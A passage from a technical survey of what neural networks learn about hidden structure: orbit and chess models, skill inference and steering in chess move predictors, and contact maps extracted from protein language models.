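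Even so, pretraining on Othello helped considerably with meaningful questions about the board. In judging which colour had more discs, the pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained on that task alone. Arbitrary labels on 100 short openings are a severe test, and a model that fails it can still have knowledge of the board that transfers to new tasks.

### Orbits without gravity

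Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. The model predicted planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as F = Gm₁m₂/r² for masses m₁ and m₂ a distance r apart.

The predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas fitted a different, meaningless law to each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these laws, force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The same program recovered Newton's law all five times when given predictions from a simple method with access to the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relies on shortcuts specific to each task rather than a single underlying law.

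In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of the failure to how the model's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so at the start of training the model treated neighbouring positions as no more related than distant ones. Even after training, the model's map of space was so rough that a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud, and the model could not compute gravity without accurate distances.

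Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. The networks' internal representations depended on how many past positions they were given. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, R² was 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The long-context network, which fits an ellipse as the astronomer Kepler did, also predicted orbits more accurately, so it had less need to compute forces.

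This reply does not fully answer the original test. The new data had one planet at a time around a sun of fixed mass, and Liu and colleagues looked for force with probes and did not test how the networks extrapolate. The two-position result is also close to inevitable. For small time steps Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t+Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−Δt) + a(t)Δt²,

where a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that holds both inputs and an accurate prediction therefore already contains the components of the force as a simple weighted sum.

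### Learning the board directly

If next-move prediction rewards tracking only part of the board, training networks to predict the whole board should remove that limitation. In *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, Walker and Lyons (2026) trained networks on 10 million human games to output the full state after every move. The state has 75 values, covering the 64 squares, whose turn it is, castling and en passant rights, and two move counters. A prediction counts as exact only if all 75 are right.

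The study compared a transformer with three recurrent designs, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet. A recurrent network updates a stored state after each move, while a transformer looks back over all the moves. The table shows the share of board states each model got exactly right in human games, in random legal games cut to the same lengths as the human games, and in full-length random games.

| Network | Human, about 8M parameters | Random, same lengths, about 8M | Human, about 40M | Random, same lengths, about 40M | Random, full length, about 40M |
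|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 74.4% | 39.1% | 99.96% | 97.4% | 72.9% |
| SLiCE | 96.6% | 74.7% | 99.95% | 96.6% | 73.5% |
| Mamba-3 | 98.1% | 81.6% | 99.99% | 99.0% | 81.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.1% | 88.4% | 99.96% | 98.7% | 61.2% |

The recurrent networks have a large advantage at the smaller size, but most of it disappears at the larger size. The large networks were at least 99.9% exact even on positions absent from the training games, so memorization does not explain the near-perfect scores on human games. The networks still make errors on random games, even though every individual move in those games also occurs in training.

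Longer games also cause more errors. The human test games average 69 moves, and the full random games average 328. After about 500 moves, none of the four large networks ever got the entire state right, although each still got 93–97% of the individual values right. Errors in the move counters are part of the cause. In full random games, Gated DeltaNet got all 64 squares right 87% of the time but both counters right only 66% of the time.

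### What "has a world model" can mean

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a network as having a world model when a simple function, such as a linear probe, can recover the state of the world from its activations. To exclude trivial cases, it also requires that no equally simple function can recover that state from the raw input or the output. By this standard, the boards in Karvonen's networks count as a world model, but those of Walker and Lyons do not, because reporting the board was the task. The force in the two-position orbit model is a borderline case.

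Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model *causal* only if it also determines some aspect of what the network produces. Karvonen's middle-layer board representation meets this condition, but Balogh and Jelasity's last-layer representations do not. Neither condition requires correct behaviour. A lookup table could play noughts and crosses perfectly without representing the board. A network can also use a board representation in most positions and still break the rules in others.

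To say that a model is reliable in every legal position is a separate and much stronger claim, and it isn't true of any next-move predictor that Balogh and Jelasity tested. Probes and edits cannot establish such reliability, because they sample only some positions. For general-purpose systems, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that researchers can hope to find at most a *local* world model, one that works only for some inputs.

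## Chess models that infer who is playing

The board determines which moves are legal, but strong and weak players often choose different moves in the same position. A network that predicts human moves can therefore reduce its errors by estimating the players' strength, a latent variable, from the moves so far.

Suppose strong players find a certain winning capture 80% of the time and weak players 20%, and the two groups are equally common. Without an estimate of the player's strength, a network's best forecast for the capture is 50%. If the earlier moves make it 90% probable that the player is strong, the best forecast is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the move that was played. Knowing the player's group for certain would cut the average loss in this position from 1 bit to 0.72 bits.

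Chess websites measure strength with an *Elo rating* or a similar number calculated from a player's results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 75%. Karvonen's networks never received these ratings, so any estimate of strength had to come from the moves. Maia-2 and Maia-3, which predict human moves, do receive both players' ratings with every position, so they only have to learn how players with those ratings move.

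### How much skill shows in the moves alone

A network could estimate players' strength from something as shallow as their choice of opening. Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, tested how well such surface patterns identify strength. They sorted Lichess games into seven groups by the average rating of the two players and trained a 5-gram model on each group. A 5-gram model predicts each move from the previous four, with no access to the board or the rules. They classified each new game by picking the group whose model gave the moves the highest total probability.

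This method picks the right group 31.7% of the time from the first 16 half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn), compared with 14.3% for guessing. With 100 half-moves, accuracy falls to 26.8%. Most of the loss is in the highest- and lowest-rated games. Accuracy drops from 43.3% to 15.3% for games with an average rating of 2250 or more, and from 37.2% to 22.3% for those at 1000 or below.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that beginners and experts become less predictable after the opening. With this method, later moves may also add mostly noise, because few four-move sequences from the middle of a game recur. Still, opening habits reveal a fair amount about a player's strength, and a network could use them without measuring how good the moves are.

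### Reading and changing the skill estimate

Karvonen first trained a linear probe to predict White's rating from the network's activations between turns 25 and 35. The probe's average error was 150 points, but a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215. White's rating was between 1550 and 1900 in most of the games, so a guess near the middle of that range was usually close.

Karvonen then reduced the task to telling players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer network, compared with 69.3% on an untrained copy. On the 8-layer network, it was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% on an untrained copy. Leaving out everyone in between makes the task easier, so the 90.5% accuracy is a poor measure of how finely the network distinguishes skill levels. But the gain over the untrained copy is large given that player ratings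 never appeared in training.

The skill probe was most accurate at the last layer, while the board probe was most accurate at an earlier layer. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network computes the board and some candidate moves in parallel with its skill estimate, and that the estimate then influences the choice of move in the final layers.

To test whether the estimate affects play, Karvonen built a *skill vector*. This is the average activation over 2,000 games by strong players minus the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Averaging cancels most of what varies from game to game, such as the position, and leaves what differs systematically between the two groups. At several layers, and at every character of the game, Karvonen then replaced the activations x with

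x′ = x + αv,

where v is the skill vector and α sets the strength of the edit. A positive α pushes the activations towards those for strong players, and a negative α towards those for weak ones. The table shows win rates over 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, rated about 1300, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Network and starting position | Unedited | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
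|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The steep fall after subtraction is weak evidence by itself, since almost any damage to a network makes it play worse. Karvonen found that over 98% of moves stayed legal, which rules out the crudest damage. The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is more convincing, because damage rarely improves play.

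Karvonen's proposed explanation is that random openings look like weak play. In the training games, a position full of pointless moves usually meant weak players, so the best prediction of the next move was another weak move. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as low-skill. Adding the vector counteracts the low estimate and restores much of the network's ability. Less ability is lost in games from the normal start, because the average training game had a rating of 1,690, already above the network's own level, so imitating those players does not weaken its play.

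The explanation is probably incomplete, because even with the vector, the win rate after random openings stays far below the 69.6% in normal games. Unfamiliar positions may also be harder for the network, as they were for the models that Balogh and Jelasity tested.

### Models that receive the ratings

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that the usual ways of weakening a chess engine do not make it play like a weaker human, and introduced Maia, a set of nine networks, each for one rating level from 1100 to 1900. Because the networks learned separately, their predictions are erratic across levels. One network may predict the right move, the next a blunder, and the one after that the right move again.

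Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine networks with one. Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, and learns a vector for each. It first converts the board into a set of features without using the ratings. Attention layers then combine these features, and each attention head has a query Q that determines which features it draws on. The ratings shift this query:

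Q* = Q + (eₐ ⊕ eₒ)W,

where eₐ and eₒ are the vectors for the player to move and the opponent, ⊕ joins them end to end, and W is a learned matrix. The same board can therefore lead to different moves at different ratings. In 27% of positions, the probability of the best move rises steadily with the rating, compared with 1% for the original Maia. Changing the rating of the player to move alters up to 22% of the predicted moves, while changing the opponent's alters up to 6%.

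*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, which represents a player's rating as a mix of two learned vectors instead of using rating categories. One vector stands for a rating of 0 and the other for 5000, so a player rated 1500 gets 70% of the first and 30% of the second. Maia-3 has 79 million parameters and correctly predicts 57.1% of human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. The previous best was 55.9%, by Allie, which has 355 million parameters and also searches ahead.

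Maia-3 also receives the seven previous positions, which raise its accuracy substantially. Apart from details such as draws by repetition, the history of a chess game does not affect the best move, so the earlier positions probably help by providing information about the players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that earlier moves show a player's plans and weaknesses. Even a model that receives the rating can therefore gain from inferring more about who is playing.

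### What changes at a lower skill setting

When Maia-2 plays like a beginner, its activations may contain less information about the position, or the same information may have less effect on its move. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) compares these explanations on more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at the lowest skill setting but switches to the best move at some higher one. The paper counts a move as a blunder if it cuts the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points.

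They defined 172 concepts that a program can check from the board, such as threats to particular pieces, and trained probes to detect each concept at each of the 11 skill settings. Average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied little between settings, with a standard deviation of 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at one setting also worked at the others, with a modest loss of accuracy. The concepts matter for these blunders, because in 93.6% of the positions the low-skill move failed to deal with at least one concept that the high-skill move dealt with.

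All 172 concepts describe the current board. Tang and colleagues had earlier found a different pattern for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, which depends on what happens next. Their probes recovered this evaluation more accurately at higher skill settings, while simple facts, such as whether the player has both bishops, were equally readable at every setting. Lower settings may therefore lose some information about how good a position is while keeping simple facts about the board.

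Jiao and colleagues next tested whether the low-skill activations contain enough information to produce the stronger move. They froze the whole network except its output layer, a linear map from the final activations to moves that holds 8.2% of the parameters. They then retrained a separate copy of this layer for each of 71 concepts to output the best move at every skill setting.

In another experiment, they left the weights unchanged and amplified internal features associated with the concept, with random features as a control. The table shows how often the model chose the best move on new positions.

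| Skill setting | Original | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

Retraining the output layer only on activations from the highest setting still raised accuracy in the lowest band to 80.0%. The information needed to choose the better move must therefore be present at both settings in much the same format.

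The 82.8% comes from selected positions, not ordinary chess. Jiao and colleagues chose positions in which Maia-2 already finds the best move at its highest setting. Each retrained layer was also given only positions in which one concept mattered. This is a considerable hint, since a player normally has to work out which feature of the board is important. On positions selected for other concepts, the retrained layers did worse on average than the original at every setting from 1200 upwards.

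The result also does not show that Maia-2 adjusts its skill in the output layer. The ratings enter the network at every transformer block, and all settings share one output layer, which has no rating input of its own. If that layer produces a blunder at one setting and the best move at another, the activations it receives must already differ. Retraining compensates for this difference after it has arisen. Jiao and colleagues also note that their experiment shows the stronger move can be recovered from the low-skill activations but does not locate the mechanism that normally suppresses that move.

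### Outplaying everyone in the training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found that a network trained to imitate chess players can sometimes outplay the best of them. They trained three networks of 50 million parameters, called ChessFormer, on Lichess games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks never received the ratings. Those limited to 1000 and 1300 both played at about 1500, while the one limited to 1500 did not exceed its limit.

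The gains depend on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how a model chooses a move from its predicted probabilities. At temperature 1, the model plays each move with its predicted probability, so a blunder predicted at 20% occurs one time in five. Near temperature 0, it almost always plays the most probable move.

An example with three players shows why this matters. Suppose A, B and C each supply a third of the training games, and each finds the only good move in two out of three positions, a score of 67%. The table compares a case in which each player goes wrong in a different position with one in which A and B make the same mistake. Each fraction is the share of players who find the good move, which is also the probability that a well-trained network gives that move.

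| | A errs in position 1, B in 2, C in 3 | A and B make the same error in 1, C errs in 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Position 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Position 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Network's score at temperature 1 | 67% | 67% |
| Network's score near temperature 0 | 100% | 67% |

At temperature 1, the network only matches the players. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that a network cannot outscore the best player at this temperature if all the players are equally represented in every position, because its expected score is then the average of theirs. Near temperature 0, the network almost always plays the move it gives the highest probability, which is in effect a majority vote of the players. This removes mistakes that different players make in different positions but keeps those that most of them share.

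The good move needs only more votes than any single mistake, even if most votes go to mistakes. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained the language model GPT-2 on text by 100 simulated experts, who each got only 20% of the facts about a fictional world right. The experts' errors were random and independent, and the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0.

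So the method fails when players tend to make the same mistakes, because the data are then not diverse enough. Zhang and colleagues think this is why the network limited to 1500 made no gain. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but the same is not true of a 1500 player compared with a 2000 player. They measured how much players' moves varied in common positions, and found the most variety in games limited to 1000 and the least in games limited to 1500.

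The evidence covers only three datasets, and the measure leaves out most middlegame positions because they occur too rarely to compare. Varied moves also don't necessarily mean independent mistakes. Both successful networks stopped near 1500, so the result could also reflect a limit on what a network of this size learns from such games.

Shared mistakes are less of a problem if players mostly reach the positions they handle best. Players who know an opening well probably also play it more often, so good moves would dominate the data for that opening. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill selection*, and it can let a model beat every individual player even when most of them share a misconception. Both voting and skill selection can work using only moves that some player would have played. Zhang and colleagues say their result shows only the removal of errors and is not evidence of new abstract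 reasoning.

### Models of individual players

Players with the same rating still differ in style, and their moves can identify them. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and Sen (2022) trained a transformer that picks the right player from thousands 98% of the time, given 100 labelled games. It also works on grandmasters, even when all its training games are by amateurs.

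Another approach is to fine-tune a separate copy of Maia for each player. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) reports that each copy is generally 4–5% more accurate at predicting its own player's moves than other players' moves. The player whose copy best predicts an unknown player's moves is therefore most likely the one who made them. Among 400 players, this method was right 98.3% of the time when it used all the moves from 100 games. With 10 games and only the moves after the 30th half-move, it was right 11% of the time, compared with 0.25% expected from guessing. Because the second test also used fewer games, the drop does not show how much the method depends on opening moves.

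Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Masters*, provide better evidence on this point. They fine-tuned Karvonen's 16-layer network separately on the games of ten grandmasters. On average, each version predicted 48.3% of its own grandmaster's moves in new games, compared with 46.6% for the versions trained on the other nine players and 46.3% for the original network. Most of the improvement was therefore specific to the player. Each version's advantage on its own grandmaster, measured by the probability it gave to the moves, was largest in the opening but continued into the endgame, so memorised openings can't fully explain it.

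All ten versions also scored better against Stockfish than the original network. This is some evidence that ChessFormer, which is the same size, had not reached the limit of what such a network can learn, although the grandmaster games were far stronger than ChessFormer's.

Fine-tuning a copy of Maia on one player's games improves its predictions only if there are about 5,000 of them, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) reduced this to about 20 games with Maia4All, described in *Learning to Imitate with Less*. They first fine-tuned Maia-2 on players with many recorded games, whom they call prototypes, and gave each one a personal vector in place of the vector for a rating category. For a new player, a second network finds the most similar prototypes and blends their vectors into a starting vector. Further training adjusts only that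 vector.

Given 800 positions from a new player's games (about 20 games), Maia4All predicts 53.2% of the player's moves, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. Starting instead from the vector for the player's rating category gives 52.5%, so the similar players supply useful information beyond the rating. With the same number of positions, the matching network can also identify a player among 1,100 candidates with 89% accuracy.

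These personal vectors still mix style with strength. Tang and colleagues plotted the starting vectors in two dimensions, and the vectors fell roughly along a line from weaker to stronger players. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) separated style from strength by building on a frozen copy of Maia-3. Maia-3 already receives the player's rating, so encoding it in the player's 32-number vector adds little. A linear probe on these vectors explained only 12% of the variation in ratings among players rated 1000 to 2500, and 16% among those above 2500. The higher figure is unsurprising because Maia-3's use of ratings becomes unreliable above about 2600, and the vectors can compensate by encoding some strength.

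Style has a small effect on prediction. Using a player's own vector instead of a generic one reduces the prediction loss by 0.28% for players rated 2250 to 2500 and by 1.39% for those rated 1000 to 1250. Carlson attributes the larger gain to the wider range of moves that weaker players consider reasonable. A new player's vector begins to help after about 60 moves, or two games. Starting from the vectors of similar players, as Maia4All does, removes this delay, but the resulting vectors reveal four times as much about the player's rating.

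## Protein language models: contact maps without structure labels

Unlike game records, protein sequences come from evolution. The latent variable behind them is the protein's physical shape, rather than the board or the players' strength, and biologists otherwise have to measure that shape in a laboratory.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which are called *residues* once they are in the chain. Since 20 kinds are common, biologists write the chain as a string over a 20-letter alphabet. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which brings together residues that are far apart in the string. Two residues are in *contact* if they lie within about 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) of each other in the folded protein. A *contact map* is a table that marks these pairs. It usually leaves out pairs fewer than six positions apart in the string, because they are often close together whatever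 the shape.

A protein language model trains only on amino acid sequences, without coordinates, distances or contacts. Even so, researchers can extract much of a protein's contact map from the trained network.

### Why related sequences reveal contacts

Residues that touch inside a protein tend to change together over evolution, which is called *coevolution*. Suppose a large residue fits against a small one. If a mutation replaces the small one with a large one, there is too little room, and the protein may no longer fold. If the neighbour then mutates to something smaller, the pair fits again. Among related proteins from different species, these two positions will therefore often hold one large and one small residue, in either order, but seldom two large ones. *Protein Structure Prediction* (He, Luo et al., 2026) describes coevolution as the key assumption behind the field's early machine-learning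 methods.

To use coevolution, biologists search databases for relatives of a protein and line them up in a *multiple sequence alignment*, a table with one protein per row and one position per column. Correlated columns suggest contacts, but positions that don't touch can also be correlated. Suppose that position A touches B and B touches C, but A and C don't touch. Suppose also that each position has two equally common types of residue, and that touching residues have matching types in 90% of the relatives. A and C then match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the relatives, well above the 50% expected by chance.

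A *Potts model* separates direct links from indirect ones. It gives each sequence x the probability

p(x) = (1/Z) exp( Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ﹤ⱼ Wᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) ),

where hᵢ(a) is high if amino acid a is favoured at position i, Wᵢⱼ(a, b) is high if a at position i goes well with b at position j, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the couplings W between A and B and between B and C already account for the 82%, so the fitted coupling between A and C is close to zero.

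Each pair of positions has a 20 × 20 table of couplings. Researchers reduce it to one score, sᵢⱼ, by taking the square root of the sum of the squares. Some positions score high with almost every other position, so a further step, *average product correction*, subtracts this background:

cᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − (total of row i × total of column j) / (total of the whole table).

The pairs with the highest corrected scores are the predicted contacts. The calculation uses no known structures. *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners* (Rao, Meier and colleagues, 2020) traces the approach to a 1999 proposal by Lapedes and colleagues, which two other groups revived in 2008 and 2009.

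Its main weakness is that it needs a lot of data for each protein. A protein of 76 residues has 2,850 pairs of positions, so its Potts model has 2,850 × 400 = 1.14 million couplings. These must all be estimated from the sequences of that protein's relatives, and when there are few relatives, the estimates are mostly noise.

### One network for every protein family

Computing Z exactly would require a sum over every possible sequence. The standard way of fitting a Potts model avoids this by predicting one residue at a time from the others, maximising

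Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | all other residues)

over the sequences in the alignment. Most protein language models learn by masked prediction, which maximises

Σᵢ∈M log p(xᵢ | all residues outside M),

where M is a random set of hidden positions, typically 15% of the sequence. Rao and colleagues describe the second objective as a generalisation of the first. In both cases, a good way to guess a hidden residue is to look at the residues it touches.

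But a Potts model covers a single family of aligned proteins, whereas a language model is trained on millions of unaligned sequences from all families and uses the same weights for each. It has to learn which positions in different proteins correspond, but what it learns from one family may help with another that has few known members.

Alexander Rives and colleagues, then at Facebook AI Research, were the first to study transformers trained this way, in *Biological structure and function emerge from scaling unsupervised learning to 250 million protein sequences* (preprint 2019, journal version 2021). They found that a linear probe could recover contacts from the network's activations. They had trained the probe on known structures, so it was unclear how much of the contact map came from the network and how much from the probe.

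### Attention heads that link touching residues

A transformer's attention heads offer a more direct view. For each residue i, a head assigns every residue j a weight that determines how much information i receives from j. The weights therefore form a table with one row and one column per residue, the same form as a contact map.

In *BERTology Meets Biology*, Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020) compared attention maps with contact maps in five protein models. They ran each model on 5,000 proteins and measured what share of the attention weights above 0.3 linked residues in contact. In each model's best head, this share was between 44.5% and 63.2%, although only 1.3% of all residue pairs were in contact.

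Each model has well over a hundred heads, so the best one could score well by chance. Vig and colleagues corrected their significance tests for this and compared the results with randomly shuffled attention weights. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance anyway. However, the measure counts only strong links, so a head could score well and still miss most contacts. The comparison also does not show that the models use these links to predict residues.

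### Scoring a predicted map

To compare methods, researchers usually report *long-range precision*. They take all pairs of residues at least 24 positions apart, rank them by predicted score, and calculate what share of the top L/2 pairs are real contacts, where L is the protein's length.

A protein of 76 residues, the length of human ubiquitin, has 52 + 51 + … + 1 = 1,378 pairs at least 24 positions apart, and L/2 is 38. If the protein has 60 long-range contacts and 30 of the 38 highest-scoring pairs are among them, the precision is 30/38 = 79%. Choosing pairs at random would give a precision of 60/1,378, or about 4%, on average. Precision does not account for the other 30 contacts, which the method missed.

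Rao and colleagues used this measure to test ESM-1b, a model with 650 million parameters and 660 attention heads. They made each head's table symmetric, applied average product correction, and fitted a logistic regression that combines the 660 values for a pair of residues into a probability of contact. The regression treats every pair separately, so it cannot add knowledge of how whole proteins fold. They fitted the regression to 20 proteins with known structures, left the language model unchanged, and tested the predictions on 14,842 other proteins.

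| Method | Known structures used | Long-range precision (top L/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Potts model, relatives from ESM-1b's training data | 0 | 43.1% |
| Potts model, best available alignments | 0 | 52.2% |
| TAPE (an earlier protein language model), regression | 20 | 14.0% |
| ESM-1 with 6 layers, regression | 20 | 16.7% |
| ESM-1b, regression | 20 | 53.3% |
| ESM-1b, regression | 1 | 50.6% |
| ESM-1b, plain average of the 10 best heads | 20, to choose the heads | 49.4% |

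ESM-1b predicts contacts much better than a Potts model limited to sequences from the same training data, but only slightly better than one with the best alignments. It beat the Potts model with the best alignments on only 55% of the proteins, measured by the top L pairs. Its lead was clearer on proteins with fewer than 1,000 known relatives, where sharing weights across families should help most.

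Most of the model's false predictions were within a few positions of a real contact. One predicted contact first looked like a mistake, but the protein works as a pair of identical chains, and the contact was between them.

### Reading contacts by averaging heads

A regression may not be necessary at all. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, averages a few selected heads without fitting any weights:

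1. Run the model once on the sequence and collect the table from each attention head.
2. Make each table symmetric and apply average product correction.
3. Keep the heads that scored the highest long-range precision on a separate set of 10 proteins with known structures. The default is to keep 10 heads.
4. Average the tables of these heads and take the pairs with the highest values as contacts.

The heads have to be chosen only once for each model. Averaging helps because different heads are best for different proteins. In the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, the successor to ESM-1b, the head that is best overall is the best for fewer than half of the proteins.

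Thorstenson says Rao and colleagues found that a plain average beats their regression, but they reported 53.3% for the regression and 49.4% for the average. In Thorstenson's own comparison, the two methods tied when both had 50 labelled proteins.

### Reading contacts by changing residues

In the second method, Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, change the input and measure how the predictions respond, without looking inside the network. They call the result a *categorical Jacobian*. A Jacobian is a table of how each output changes with each input, and the inputs here are categories (the amino acids).

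1. Run the model on the original sequence. For each position it outputs 20 scores, or *logits*, one for each possible amino acid.
2. Replace the first residue with another amino acid, run the model again, and subtract the original logits from the new ones at every position.
3. Repeat this for every amino acid at every position.
4. For each pair of positions, this gives a 20 × 20 table of changes. Centre the values, make the result symmetric, and reduce each table to one score with the same formulas as for a Potts model.

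The original amino acid at each position needs no new run, so a protein of length L takes 19L + 1 runs. For 76 residues that is 1,445 runs, while head averaging takes one.

Applied to a Potts model, this procedure returns the couplings themselves. The logit for amino acid b at position j is hⱼ(b) plus the couplings between b and every other residue. Changing residue i from a to a′ leaves all but one of these terms as they were, so the logit changes by

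Wᵢⱼ(a′, b) − Wᵢⱼ(a, b).

Centring the values then removes the dependence on the original amino acid a. For a language model, the same calculation gives the nearest equivalent of the couplings, but only around one sequence.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,431 proteins, using the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2. The Jacobian had a long-range precision of 80%, compared with 67% for a linear coevolution model fitted to alignments and 87% for ESM-2's own contact predictor, which its developers had trained on known structures. Every protein had more than 1,000 relatives in its alignment, which favors the linear model, so the Jacobian's lead is not just a result of small alignments.

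### The two methods compared

Thorstenson compared the methods on 29 proteins, selected because they and their close relatives were unlikely to be in the training data of the models below. The table shows long-range precision for the top L/2 pairs.

| Model | Best single head | Categorical Jacobian | Average of 10 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 650 million parameters | 39.6% | 36.9% | 45.9% |
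| ESM-2, 3 billion parameters | 34.7% | 36.9% | 46.3% |
| ProtT5-XL | 35.4% | 35.9% | 41.8% |
| ESM-1b | 34.0% | 28.9% | 34.8% |

For ProtT5-XL, Thorstenson used a variant of the Jacobian that measures changes in the activations instead of the logits. The average of 10 heads scores higher than the Jacobian in all four models, but the four results are not independent because they use the same 29 proteins. For ESM-1b, the average scores barely higher than the best single head. All these scores are far below those on older benchmarks, either because the models had seen relatives of the proteins in those benchmarks or because the new proteins are harder.

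Both methods fail on models that process proteins from left to right. Thorstenson tested two versions of one such model, ProGen2. In the 6.4-billion-parameter version, the best single head reached 19.3% on 200 proteins from the older benchmark, compared with 67.8% for the smaller ESM-2. The average of 10 heads reached 11.2%, and the variant of the Jacobian reached only 5.6%. The 2.7-billion-parameter version did even worse on a smaller set.

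A left-to-right model predicts the earlier residue of a pair without access to the later one, so a symmetric contact map is less useful to it. But it can still use the earlier residue to predict the later one, and Othello-GPT, which also processes its input from left to right, represents its board. Thorstenson acknowledges that two models from one family aren't enough to show that the direction of processing is the cause.

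It is also possible that ProGen2 represents contacts in a form that neither method can detect. A probe trained on its activations, like those for Othello and chess, could test this. The Jacobian has also had trouble with RNA language models. *Detecting and quantifying overparametrization in RNA language models with REDIAL* (2026) found it noisy and got a clearer signal by perturbing the input differently.

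### How far "without supervision" holds

None of these language models used known structures in pretraining, but the methods for reading out contacts differ in how much they rely on them. The categorical Jacobian has no parameters fitted to structures, but known contacts influenced its design. Zhang and colleagues first tried small numerical changes to the input, which barely affected ESM-2's output. They then chose to swap whole amino acids because this gave the most accurate contact maps.

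Head averaging uses 10 labelled proteins, and the main regression of Rao and colleagues uses 20. In head averaging, the choice of heads could not have supplied the contacts themselves. There are about 4 × 10²¹ ways to choose 10 of ESM-1b's 660 heads, so the choice carries at most 72 bits of information, far too little to store the contact maps of 14,842 test proteins.

Most of ESM-1b's 53.3% must depend on what that model had learned, not on a general rule for guessing contacts that the regression learned from the labels. Such a rule should also work on a poor language model, but with the same 20 labelled proteins, the regression reached only 14.0% on TAPE and 16.7% on the small ESM-1. This comparison serves as a control, like the untrained networks in the Othello and chess experiments.

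Rao and colleagues also trained the regression without any known structures. They fitted Potts models to the alignments of 20 proteins and used the strongest couplings as training labels in place of real contacts. Precision on the test proteins was still 51.3%.

More labelled proteins make the results more dependable. With only one, the precision for the top L pairs depended heavily on which protein was chosen, and its standard deviation over 100 regressions was 8.9 percentage points. With 20 proteins, the standard deviation was 0.3 points. Using far more labels added little precision. On 15 difficult proteins from a prediction contest, a probe of the kind Rives and colleagues used, trained on 700 times as many structures, reached 20.1% for the top L pairs, compared with 18.6% for the regression.

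It is fair to say that the models learn contacts without supervision, although some methods for extracting the contacts use a few labels to find where the models encode them.

### From contacts to atomic coordinates

A contact map shows only which residues are closer together than a certain distance, not the protein's full structure. A protein and its mirror image have the same map. He et al. note that a set of predicted contacts does not generally determine one physically valid shape. Older methods passed the contacts to a separate program that searched for a shape to fit them, and any errors in the contacts carried over into that shape.

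ESMFold, a system built on ESM-2, predicts atomic coordinates directly. It feeds the language model's activations into a second network, the folding trunk, which was trained on three-dimensional structures. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, takes an alignment of related proteins as input, but ESMFold needs only the protein's own sequence because the language model supplies the evolutionary information that would otherwise come from the alignment. The accuracy of ESMFold's structures comes from both the language model and the supervised folding trunk.

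### ESMC and ESMFold2

On 27 May 2026, Biohub (2026), a non-profit research organisation where Rives is now head of science, released the next generation of these models. The language model, ESMC, was trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences and comes in versions with 300 million, 600 million and 6 billion parameters. The largest has 80 layers and took 2.37 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, according to Biohub's *ESMC 6B hf*.

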